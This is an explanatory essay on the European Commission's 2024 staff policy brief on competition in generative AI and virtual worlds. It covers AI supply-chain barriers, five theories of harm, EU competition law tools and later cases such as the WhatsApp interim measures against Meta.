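# The European Commission's 2024 policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds

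## The brief, its sources and the law behind it

*Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* is a 13-page policy brief by Klaus Kowalski, Cristina Volpin and Zsolt Zombori, officials of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. They worked in DG Competition, the department that enforces EU law on cartels, abuses of market power and mergers. The brief was published on 19 September 2024, the third of that year's Competition Policy Briefs. It describes how companies compete in generative AI and in virtual worlds, names five ways in which competition in generative AI could fail, and reviews the legal tools the Commission could use in response.

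The authors define generative AI as neural networks that produce text, images and other content after training on large amounts of data. Virtual worlds are persistent, immersive 3D environments where people can meet, work, trade or play, and where a manufacturer can test a digital copy of a factory. About eight pages cover generative AI and a little over two cover virtual worlds. The authors do not discuss algorithmic collusion, in which companies' software helps them coordinate prices, or the use of AI by competition authorities.

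According to a disclaimer on the front page, the content does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position and the authors alone are responsible for it. The European Commission went further in its announcement, *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), stating that the brief does not represent a Commission position. It said that staff wrote the brief and that it offers elements of a "preliminary framework" for analysing cases. The brief contains no finding that any company broke the law.

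### From consultation to publication

The work began publicly on 9 January 2024, when the European Commission opened two calls for contributions, one on each technology. *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, the text of the calls, explains that digital services often become more valuable as more people use them (a network effect), so a market can "tip" towards one supplier, after which harmful conduct is hard for an authority to undo. The Commission therefore wanted to look for competition problems before they arose. It asked ten open questions about virtual worlds and twelve about generative AI, including which inputs a developer needs, which competition issues "will likely emerge", and whether a company present at several levels of the industry has an advantage over others. The questions were only a guide, and contributors could answer whichever they liked, anonymously if they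 wished.

The European Commission pursued casework alongside the consultation from the first day. In its press release *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), it also disclosed that it had sent requests for information to several large digital companies and was checking whether EU merger rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In March the Commission sent formal requests under its antitrust rules to companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, named them in a speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. Two further rounds of requests followed in June, about exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI and about Google's arrangement to pre-install a small AI model on some Samsung devices.

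DG Competition had received around 120 contributions on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds by the deadline of 11 March or soon after. Kowalski and colleagues report that most of those on generative AI came from companies or business representatives, and the rest from academics, policy groups, public authorities, civil society and law firms. They also drew on interviews with companies and others in the sector.

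A workshop on 28 June 2024 brought some of these people together. Ingrid Vandenborre's account for the law firm Skadden, *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, lists three panels. The first, on virtual worlds, included the French software company Dassault Systèmes and a trade association for extended reality. The second, on generative AI, included lawyers for Google and for the French developer Mistral AI, a professor of software engineering and a data scientist from the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The third, on enforcement, included officials from the Portuguese and Hungarian competition authorities, a private competition lawyer and the head of an association of small digital businesses. Consumer organisations, publishers and chip makers had no speaker on any panel.

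The event also included three speeches. Olivier Guersent, the head of DG Competition, summarised the written contributions, a number of which warned against regulating too early or too late. Benoît Cœuré, president of the French competition authority, presented an opinion on generative AI that his authority published that day. Vestager closed the event with a speech much sharper than the brief. She said that search, e-commerce and social networks were "almost monopolized" and that enforcers had to start from that reality. Three months later, Kowalski and colleagues reported that market participants describe generative AI as very dynamic, with many developers of different sizes. Both statements can be true because they concern different markets, but the contrast shows how much the brief relies on what companies say about themselves.

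### What the evidence can support

Replies to a consultation are opinions, usually from people with a stake in the outcome. *Call for Contributions* (2024) is a typical example. It comes from Video Games Europe, which introduces itself as the voice of the industry in Europe. In the summary, the association calls the sector "vibrant and competitive" and asks that any new regulation be proportionate and follow extensive talks with industry. There is nothing improper in this, and the association may be right, but one would expect a trade association to write it whatever the state of competition.

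The brief's footnotes make the replies hard to weigh. A typical footnote cites the "responses to Questions 1 and 7" without naming a respondent or giving a count, so a reader cannot tell from the brief how many contributors raised a concern. Readers can find out by going through the submissions, which the Commission published with the brief. They cannot check the information requests and interviews this way, because those files are not public. The requests and interviews are probably the better evidence, since the requests concerned actual contracts between named companies.

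The brief has few numbers, and the authors did not measure the market themselves. They took their figures for the price of advanced AI chips and the waiting time to buy them from articles on the technology site Tom's Hardware, and a figure for renewable energy from a company press release. They suggest ways to calculate market shares in an industry where many products earn little revenue so far, such as counting users or the volume of text processed, but do not calculate any. They write that defining a market is a job for a full investigation and that they are offering "starting hypotheses".

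Such material can show fairly well which inputs matter. Vandenborre records broad agreement on the generative AI panel that developers need computing power, good data, investment and talent. Google and Mistral AI have different interests in most arguments about competition, so a point on which their lawyers agree deserves some trust. Consultation replies, however many, would not settle whether any company is withholding one of those inputs from its rivals, or with what effect.

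### The law in outline

The brief refers throughout to two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and two EU regulations.

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) if these may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Either is enough, so a price-fixing pact is unlawful even if it fails. The article's third paragraph, reproduced in the treaty extract *Common Rules on Competition Taxation and Approximation of Laws* (2023), provides an exemption. An agreement can be exempt only if it meets four conditions: it must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share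 of the benefit, contain only restrictions that are indispensable to those aims, and not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The exemption matters for AI because a large cloud company and a small developer may well build something together that neither could build alone.

Article 102 concerns the conduct of companies, usually a single company, that already hold great power in a market. The text on EUR-Lex (2016), the EU's public database of law, prohibits "any abuse" of a dominant position that may affect trade between member states. Its examples include unfair prices, limits on technical development that hurt consumers, worse terms for some trading partners than for others, and contracts that oblige a customer to accept something unrelated. Dominance, meaning enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers, is lawful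 in itself, so an authority has to establish first the dominant position and then the abuse. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) explains that, under guidelines the Commission adopted in September 2026, dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40%, though not ruled out.

The EU Merger Regulation lets the Commission examine "concentrations", meaning mergers and other lasting changes in who controls a business, before they take effect. Vestager (2024) said in her *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* that a partnership counts as a concentration only if one partner gains a controlling influence over the other. The companies must also have enough turnover to meet the regulation's thresholds. Promising start-ups often earn very little, so their sale can fall below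 the thresholds however much the buyer pays. In some of these cases, a national authority can review the deal itself or refer it to the Commission.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for a small group of very large platforms. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for particular services from a list of core platform services, which includes search engines, operating systems and social networks. The company must then comply with fixed obligations for those services, without anyone first having to prove dominance or abuse. Generative AI is not on the list. Kowalski and colleagues say the DMA can still apply to it if an AI company itself offers a listed service and meets the gatekeeper criteria, or if a gatekeeper builds AI features into a designated service, in which case the obligations extend to those features. An AI developer outside both situations has no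 duties under the DMA, and the Commission would have to rely on the treaty articles or merger control.

### Other authorities' work in 2023 and 2024

DG Competition came to the subject after several of its peers, and the brief's footnotes cite them often. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a first report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, in September 2023. Its April 2024 update set out six principles for competition and consumer protection, according to the CMA's page for the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024). Portugal's authority followed in November 2023 with what Schiffrin and Ronen (2024), in *EU Competition Authorities Discuss Regulating Generative AI*, describe as the first comprehensive report by an EU competition authority. The French opinion of June 2024,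 which the Autorité de la concurrence summarises in *Generative artificial intelligence*, drew on the views of about 40 parties and 10 associations and concentrated on chips, cloud services, data and skilled staff. Unlike the brief, it proposed that the Commission consider gatekeeper status for companies whose cloud services give customers access to AI models. The heads of four agencies signed the *Joint statement* on 23 July 2024: Vestager for the Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Jonathan Kanter for the US Department of Justice and Lina Khan for the US Federal Trade Commission. They warned that a few companies could control the key inputs, that large digital firms could extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships could help those firms to neutralise challengers. In response, they endorsed fair dealing, interoperability (products that work with one another) and choice.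 They also named algorithmic price-fixing as a risk, which the brief leaves out. The statement created no joint powers, and each agency's decisions remained "sovereign and independent". The agreement among these agencies carries some weight as evidence, but less than the number of reports suggests, because the French authority and the Commission both relied heavily on consulting the industry.

### A staff paper that lawyers read as a framework

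Readers outside the Commission gave the brief more authority than its disclaimer allows. Agence Europe called it "guidelines" in the headline of its report, *European Commission publishes guidelines on competition in field of generative AI*. The law firm Hausfeld, in *The EC's Competition Policy Brief on competition in Generative AI*, acknowledged its unofficial status but still called it a new framework for enforcement. As a precedent, Hausfeld noted that the Commission published a brief in May 2024 on agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff, and two months later opened its first investigation of such an agreement, against the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo.

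The 2024 brief lacks the standing of formal guidelines. The September 2026 guidelines on Article 102, for example, are a formal Communication from the Commission, as the European Commission's page *Application of Article 102 TFEU* records. According to the Commission's press release *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), they followed a three-year consultation, and national authorities and courts may use them as a reference. A company would gain no protection by following the 2024 brief to the letter, and the Commission could not rest a case on it.

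Hausfeld's precedent is also only one case, and two months is a short time in antitrust, so the investigation of the delivery companies was more likely in preparation when the earlier brief appeared than a result of it. If so, the precedent fits the AI brief rather well. The information requests had gone out months before the AI brief was published. Its central section is headed "a reference framework", and in places it goes beyond personal opinion to report what DG Competition is examining or what the Commission has concluded about a deal. Eleven days after publication, Vestager recommended the brief to an audience of competition officials and economists, regrouped its five risks as three, and told them that these risks had already led the Commission to open several investigations into AI partnerships.

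## The AI supply chain and its barriers to entry

Kowalski and colleagues treat generative AI as a value chain, a series of linked markets in which one firm's product is the next firm's input. A company that wants to build a foundation model first needs the upstream inputs, which are data, specialised chips, computing capacity and skilled staff. It then pre-trains the model on an enormous amount of text or images, using thousands of chips, and often fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The products people use, such as chatbots, office software and phone assistants, are downstream, as are the channels through which customers find them, including online marketplaces and devices.

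The policy brief examines this chain for bottlenecks, parts where competition is vulnerable because an input is scarce, products do not work together or newcomers cannot reach customers. Some bottlenecks are also barriers to entry, which are costs or obstacles that keep new firms out or stop small ones growing. A chip shortage that delays every developer equally is not a barrier to entry, because it slows the whole industry without giving any developer an advantage.

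### Four tendencies

Kowalski and colleagues identified four tendencies that they expected to shape these markets. The first is for firms to own several links of the supply chain or to form partnerships for the inputs they lack. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all run cloud services, develop models and sell applications, and small developers often turn to one of them for computing capacity. According to press reports cited in the brief, Microsoft gave OpenAI and Mistral AI capacity at cost, and Amazon did the same for Anthropic, in exchange for access to the start-ups' technology and intellectual property. Such deals can let a small firm enter a market that it otherwise could not, but they can also leave it dependent on a supplier that sells competing models.

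Developers form the same kind of partnership to reach customers. A model built into a popular office program has millions of potential users on its first day, which a start-up could hardly achieve alone. However, the program's owner decides which models those users see.

The third tendency is towards smaller models. Developers had long relied on "scaling laws", the observation that a model performs better as the model and its training data grow. If a good model had to be large, only firms above a certain size could recover the cost. The brief suggested that models small enough to run on a phone or tablet without an internet connection could be a way round this. These can also be faster and better for privacy. But phone makers choose what to pre-install, and DG Competition was already examining Google's pre-installation arrangement with Samsung.

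Finally, developers were releasing open and closed models side by side. The authors distinguish four degrees of openness:

- fully open: outsiders get the source code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training);
- partially open: outsiders get the weights but not the source code;
- closed source: outsiders send requests through an interface called an API and see only the output;
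- fully closed: outsiders have no access at all.

A company can run a model with published weights on its own machines and adapt it freely, which it cannot do through an API. In practice, people use the word "open" loosely. The policy brief's example of an open-source model is Meta's Llama, which does not meet the brief's definition of fully open because Meta has not published the training data.

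### Data, chips and skilled staff

Developers have pre-trained successful models on public web data, but it is unclear how far copyright law allows this, and specialised models need material that is harder to find. Developers can instead buy licences from publishers and news outlets, but Kowalski and colleagues conclude from the consultation that these cost enough to keep out start-ups that lack a large platform's money. They quote no licence fees, so the claim rests on the respondents' word. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, can fill some of the gaps, though respondents generally did not consider it a full substitute. Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that generating it takes computing power, so a developer that saves on data pays more for chips.

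At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly 12 months for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training large models. Kowalski and colleagues put the wait at 3 to 4 months by the time they wrote. That figure was already out of date, since the headline of an April 2024 article in their own footnote gives 8 to 12 weeks. The shortage therefore looks temporary, but cost is a more lasting barrier. They put the price of an H100 at up to $30,000 or $40,000, so 10,000 chips cost $300 million to $400 million before the buyer has paid for a building or electricity. Another article in the footnote reports that AMD's competing chip cost $10,000 to $15,000.

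A developer can rent computing capacity instead of buying chips. "Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds" reports that there are many suppliers but that prices are very high. Data centres also need so much electricity that cloud companies were racing to secure it. In May 2024, Microsoft and the energy company Brookfield agreed on more than 10.5 gigawatts of new renewable power, reportedly almost eight times the largest previous corporate purchase of this kind.

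Skilled staff are scarce too. Start-ups can offer shares, but some respondents said that they could not match the pay and conditions at large firms, especially American ones. The consultation found little sign of non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, and the brief describes the job market as dynamic. Vipra and Korinek add that engineers need years to learn this work, so higher pay does not quickly produce more of them, and a newcomer has to recruit at least some of its staff from the market leaders. Large firms can also recruit from start-ups, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection's staff.

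### Running costs, feedback and lock-in

Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, but a generative model has to compute every answer afresh, at a cost Kowalski and colleagues call "very high". They see this as a marked difference from earlier digital markets and think that the costs of computing answers and of pre-training together strongly favour large companies.

Whether user feedback creates a barrier to entry is less certain. A developer cannot keep pre-training a model on new material, because each round takes too much time and money, but the model can still learn from users who correct an answer or upload a document. If more users lead to better answers, and better answers attract more users, the leading developer's advantage grows. Plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to outside services, could have a similar effect, since a chatbot with many of them is more useful.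 Respondents disagreed about how strong these effects would be. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek considered such network effects minor compared with economies of scale.

Lock-in, when a customer cannot change supplier without heavy cost or loss, arises in the cloud market and spreads to AI. A provider gives a start-up credits that work only on that provider's cloud. The start-up builds its systems there, with tools that may not work elsewhere. Later it commits to a certain amount of spending over several years in return for a discount. By then, leaving means rebuilding the software, moving the data and losing the discount, and the start-up's software licences may have worse terms on a rival's cloud. The brief cites work on lock-in by the French and British competition authorities, and reports that DG Competition had met similar allegations in its own cloud investigations. The Commission has since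 taken up cloud services under the Digital Markets Act.

### What lowers the barriers

Kowalski and colleagues also list eight factors that make entry easier. Open models come first, because a newcomer can build on one instead of paying for pre-training. The others include free, high-quality databases, staff who can change employer, specialised models for particular industries, partnerships without exclusivity, and technical standards that let one company's model work with another's cloud. Customers who can switch providers, or use several at once ("multi-homing"), also weaken any advantage a leader gets from its size.

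Start-ups and other small firms can also pre-train or fine-tune models on public supercomputers from EuroHPC, a partnership of governments and industry. By September 2024, EuroHPC had put eight into service in EU countries and was building a ninth, Jupiter, in Germany. These shared machines are less suited to answering customers' questions day and night, so they do little to reduce running costs.

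Several EU laws affect these barriers. The Copyright Directive allows researchers to mine text and data for scientific purposes, but Article 4(3) lets rightsholders refuse mining for other purposes, so a commercial developer may have to negotiate with them. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to comply with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. This removes an advantage of training under laxer rules, but it does not make data cheaper.

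The most relevant law on lock-in is the Data Act of December 2023. Its rules on switching, from Article 23 onwards, apply to cloud providers and other data processing services. The policy brief says the Act will "potentially" make it easier for customers to change provider, move their data and connect services, at no cost. The caution is justified because, even with free transfer, a customer that leaves would lose its unused credits and might still owe the money it had promised to spend.

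### Natural monopoly or open field?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable foundation models tended towards natural monopoly. Training costs the same whether a model then answers a thousand questions or a billion. If training costs *F*, each answer costs *c* and the firm sells *q* answers, the average cost of an answer is *F*/*q* + *c*. With an illustrative *F* of $100 million (Vipra and Korinek cite a higher estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4), a firm that sells a billion answers must recover 10 cents of training cost on each, and a firm that sells ten billion only 1 cent. The smaller firm cannot match the larger one's price unless its *c* is much lower. Vipra and Korinek also expected economies of scope, since the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code. They expected intense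 competition behind the frontier, because smaller models need fewer chips and less specialised engineers.

Vipra and Korinek's argument does not fit easily with the 2024 brief, because they took *c* to be very low and Kowalski and colleagues call it very high. The larger *c* is relative to *F*/*q*, the less a firm gains from extra customers. Costly answers therefore weaken the case for a natural monopoly, but they also make it harder for a poor firm to start. Later accounts are closer to Vipra and Korinek's view. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving its customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion, about four times as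 much.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, gave DG Competition nearly the opposite view. Its *Comments to the European Commission's Directorate General for Competition* found no evidence of significant barriers in data, computing or talent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI had built leading models without the user data a social network holds, and Mistral had done so with fewer than 50 employees. ITIF estimated that training GPT-4 took 25,000 chips about 2,300 hours, which at less than a dollar an hour per chip came to under $50 million. It argued that this sum, though large for a person, was not a barrier for a firm in this business.

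The examples are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three companies had deals with large cloud firms. They show that a start-up can enter with a large partner, as Kowalski and colleagues also found. ITIF took those deals as a sign that cloud firms compete for developers, and this view has some merit. ITIF's cost figure covers only the final training run. Vipra and Korinek note that such estimates usually leave out the earlier trial runs.

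The 2023 picture of a single leader was soon out of date, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledged in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They counted 16 laboratories whose models had passed the original GPT-4. In a ranking based on users' choices between pairs of answers, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price is barely above the cost of producing one more unit. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as proof that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". ITIF was right that newcomers could enter the market, but not that the cost of entry was modest. Korinek and Vipra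 still thought that economies of scale and scope might concentrate the market later.

### Cheaper models, costlier infrastructure

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Eight of them now offer the best model at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model usually keeps such a position for only a few months. The OECD attributes these changes partly to open-source models, which lower the cost of entry and put pressure on incumbents' prices, but it warns that these models can also draw users into one company's wider set of products.

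A company that uses AI agents heavily may pay more in total even as prices fall. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots do. Running costs therefore still matter, now for the customer as well as the developer.

Upstream investment has grown enormously. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Three cloud providers held 74% of the world market in 2023, and Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Those shares are too old to show whether concentration has increased since, and the OECD leaves open whether concentration harms competition. But they fit the pattern that Kowalski and colleagues described, in which many developers compete with one another while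 renting from the same few suppliers. ITIF's estimate for GPT-4 now looks out of date. Anthropic spent almost 200 times as much, $9.7 billion, on half a year of research computing and infrastructure, although that covers far more than one training run.

### Anthropic outgrows the picture

The 2024 brief presents a developer like Anthropic as a small, innovative firm that needs a large partner, but Anthropic is no longer small. It raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

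Anthropic still needs large partners. Kahn reports that it has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, most of it from four suppliers that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic must pay much of that money even if its customers make little use of Claude. The sum would equal more than 14 years of sales at the revenue of early 2026, though sales had grown fourteenfold in a year. Google also competes directly with Anthropic through its Gemini models. Anthropic can at least use the competition between its suppliers to bargain with them, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it plans data centres of its own.

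Anthropic's strategic partners do not control the company through their shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no vote. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Any influence the partners have comes from supplying computing power.

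Anthropic's own customers are much freer. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but the company has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that offer a discount in return for a minimum spend. Cloud providers use the same kind of contract, which Kowalski and colleagues count among the causes of lock-in. The discount can be a fair exchange for predictable income, but if these contracts spread among AI developers, customers will find it harder to switch when a cheaper model comes out.

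### Virtual worlds

Kowalski and colleagues divide virtual worlds into three layers. Enabling technologies include headsets, chips, networks and "digital twins" (virtual copies of objects such as engines or factories). Platforms, such as Meta Horizon for consumers and Nvidia's Omniverse for industry, host the worlds. Services, from virtual classrooms to remote surgery, run on the platforms. Meta, Apple and Microsoft are active in more than one layer.

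Network effects are a more familiar problem in virtual worlds than in generative AI. Users attract service providers, who attract more users, and a small platform may get neither. A customer who leaves may also lose a digital twin or other purchases. Many contributors therefore wanted open standards that would let people carry these between platforms. Others argued that closed systems offer better security and a more tailored experience, and ITIF wanted open and closed systems to compete. Some contributors feared "kill zones", areas where a large company's ecosystem discourages others from investing.

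ITIF replied that the market was too small and unsettled for any company to distort it. The three leading headset makers sold 20.3 million units between 2016 and 2021, while Apple sold 232 million iPhones in 2023 alone. Those figures are too old to describe the market in 2026, and they only partly support ITIF's argument, because Meta's Quest 2 alone made up three-quarters of the headset sales.

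## The five competition risks and the rules against abuse

Kowalski and colleagues set out five theories of harm for generative AI. A theory of harm is a reasoned account of how particular conduct would damage competition. The five risks are:

1. Large digital firms with preferential access to key inputs grant them to others exclusively, or keep competitors from getting them.
2. Large providers of foundation models use their market power to limit choice or distort competition downstream, where companies distribute and sell AI applications.
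3. Agreements between competitors weaken the competition between them, or let them exchange commercially sensitive information unlawfully.
4. Vertically integrated firms set prices that squeeze other firms' margins.
5. Firms make "killer" or "reverse killer" acquisitions, which eliminate young competitors and protect the buyer's position.

DG Competition said it would watch for these five risks in particular, but not only these. Killer acquisitions fall mainly under merger control. For the other risks, Article 101 applies if companies agree on the conduct and Article 102 if a dominant company engages in it, so a single exclusive contract can breach both.

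### Withheld inputs and tied products

Computing power is the simplest example of a withheld input. A large digital firm could reserve its AI infrastructure for one developer, or serve that developer on better terms than everyone else. A dominant firm that runs a cloud and also develops models could refuse to serve competing developers. Kowalski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a dominant firm that hires away a competitor's key employees, and to a powerful buyer that obtains an exclusive licence from a specialised data source. The harm depends on what alternatives developers have. An exclusive licence for one archive of medical images matters far less when developers can buy ten similar archives than when they can buy none.

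In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. It set out to examine whether Google gives itself privileged access to that content in a way that disadvantages rival developers, which would be a case of withheld inputs, and whether it imposes unfair terms on publishers. The second issue does not fit clearly under any of the five risks, which concern lost competition more than the treatment of suppliers. Article 102 does cover it, and Kowalski and colleagues mention unfair trading conditions in their conclusion.

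The brief's downstream examples are more familiar. A firm that sells many developers' models through its own marketplace could display its own model prominently and push the others down the page (self-preferencing). It could also require customers who want its model to take its search engine too (tying). The Commission has already won cases against Google on both theories, over its shopping service and its Android operating system, so it would not need new law for AI.

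DG Competition opened an inquiry into whether pre-installing Gemini Nano, a small Google model, on Samsung phones would make other models harder to install or use on those phones. Kowalski and colleagues reported the inquiry as open and gave no finding. In July 2026 the Commission announced measures on rival AI services on Android phones, but it did so under the Digital Markets Act, and the measures concern access to the phone's functions, not the choice of pre-installed model.

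### Agreements between rivals and squeezed margins

Kowalski and colleagues give no example of collusion in their list, but they later mention agreements between employers to fix wages or not to hire each other's staff, which would matter in an industry so short of engineers. Competitors could also share information through partnerships. A cloud company that invests in a developer while selling a competing model might learn the developer's prices or release dates.

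The policy brief covers margin squeeze in a single sentence. In general, a squeeze exists if the retail price minus the wholesale price is less than the downstream cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm sells access to its model for €8 per unit of use and sells its own finished application for €9. Turning the model into an application costs €2 per unit. An equally efficient rival that buys access has total costs of €10 and has to match the price of €9, so it loses €1 on every unit. The integrated firm can still make a profit. If running the model costs it €3 per unit, its total cost is €5 and it earns €4.

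The calculation is harder with real prices, because application makers often pay by the token, while a developer may sell its own application for a flat monthly fee. The retail price per unit then depends on how much each subscriber uses, so the same fee could squeeze rivals who serve heavy users but leave a comfortable margin for those who serve light users. An authority would need the developer's usage records to determine whether the fee squeezes rivals.

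### Defining the market and measuring power

A firm can be dominant only in a particular market, so a case under Article 102 starts by defining one. Kowalski and colleagues suggest separate upstream markets for the inputs that developers buy, such as pre-training data, cloud capacity, data centre services and engineering talent. Downstream, they suggest markets for foundation model services. An authority could divide these further by whether the models serve consumers or businesses, run in the cloud or on devices, are general or specialised, and handle one kind of content or several. How the market is divided can decide the case, because a developer with a small share of all foundation models could still have most of the market for models that run on phones.

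The next step is to measure power, usually by market share. In place of revenue, Kowalski and colleagues suggest:

- the number of users, interactions or tokens processed;
- the cost and power of the computing capacity that answers users' requests;
- purchases or downloads, including models that others derive from an open one;
- the number of requests that outside software sends through the developer's API.

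Counting users and counting tokens can give opposite answers. Suppose firm A has 80 million users and processes 20 billion tokens a day, while firm B has 20 million users and processes 80 billion. If they are the only two firms, A has 80% of the market by users but 20% by tokens. Under the 40% yardstick in the Commission's 2026 guidelines, an authority that counts users would suspect A of dominance, while one that counts tokens would suspect B.

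A's average user accounts for 250 tokens a day and B's for 4,000, which suggests that A runs a consumer chatbot and B serves programmers or automated agents. The two firms may not be in the same market. The brief offers no rule for choosing between measures, and an authority that picked one after deciding which firm to pursue would deserve little trust. Basing the choice on the alleged harm would be better. If the concern is access to consumers, the natural measure is the number of users.

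Even an accurate market share can understate the power a company gets from an "ecosystem", a core product with others connected to it. Kowalski and colleagues cite the Commission's 2023 decision to block Booking, the hotel reservation company, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Besides market shares, the Commission considered network effects and customers' tendency to stay with one provider or accept its default options. A chatbot built into a popular phone or office program could benefit in the same way. This reasoning is realistic, but it leaves more to an authority's judgement than a share of sales does, and gives companies less certainty about their legal position.

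### Meta closes WhatsApp to rival assistants

The most complete test of these ideas so far concerns WhatsApp. Companies connect their systems to it through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API, for example to answer customers' questions. Developers of AI assistants used the interface too. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 50 million people who used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

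On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025. On 9 February it warned Meta of interim measures in a statement of objections, a formal document that sets out its case. Meta readmitted rivals on 4 March, for a fee. The Commission replied in April that the fee amounted to another ban. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

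The order of 9 June 2026 gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order would last until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

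Interim measures bind a company before the Commission has proved its case, but the Commission must still show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that WhatsApp appears to have been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that Meta appears to be abusing that position in the separate, growing market for AI assistants. The Commission has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

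This was the second such order under the regulation that has governed EU antitrust procedure since 2004. The Commission made the first in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom, although its press release on Meta gives the year as 2009. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright link the renewed use of these orders to the 2024 brief, which promised that DG Competition would use every tool it had.

The Commission was fast by its own standards. Meta faced an order less than eight months after changing its terms, whereas the Commission's investigations last almost four years on average, according to a study Kirkwood cites. But national authorities in Italy and Brazil secured exemptions for their own users sooner. The Italian authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it, a practice close to the brief's example of tying.

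Meta's ban does not fit neatly into the brief's five numbered risks, and an official who worked only from that list might have missed the first big case. Meta's apparent power is in messaging, not foundation models, and access to WhatsApp is a way to reach customers, whereas the brief's key inputs are things a developer needs to build a model. Kowalski and colleagues did warn, in their account of market tendencies, that established firms could exclude competitors by controlling distribution channels.

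### From newspaper delivery to Android Auto

Even a dominant company may normally choose its customers. The leading exception comes from the European Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a newspaper with 3.6% of Austrian daily circulation. The company wanted to pay Mediaprint, whose two papers had 46.8%, to include *Der Standard* in its early-morning home delivery network. Bronner argued that the post came too late in the morning and that it had too few subscribers to run its own network.

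Under the Court's strict test, a refusal like Mediaprint's is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, if it has no objective justification, and if access is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Access was not indispensable for Bronner because it could use the post, shops and kiosks, even though these were less convenient. The test protects the incentive to invest, since few companies would build a network if any competitor could demand access to it.

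Google relied on this reasoning in a case about Android Auto, its software for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, for finding and booking charging stations. In 2018 Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, and the Italian competition authority later fined Google more than €102 million. JuicePass could exist without Android Auto, so under *Bronner* Google had a good defence.

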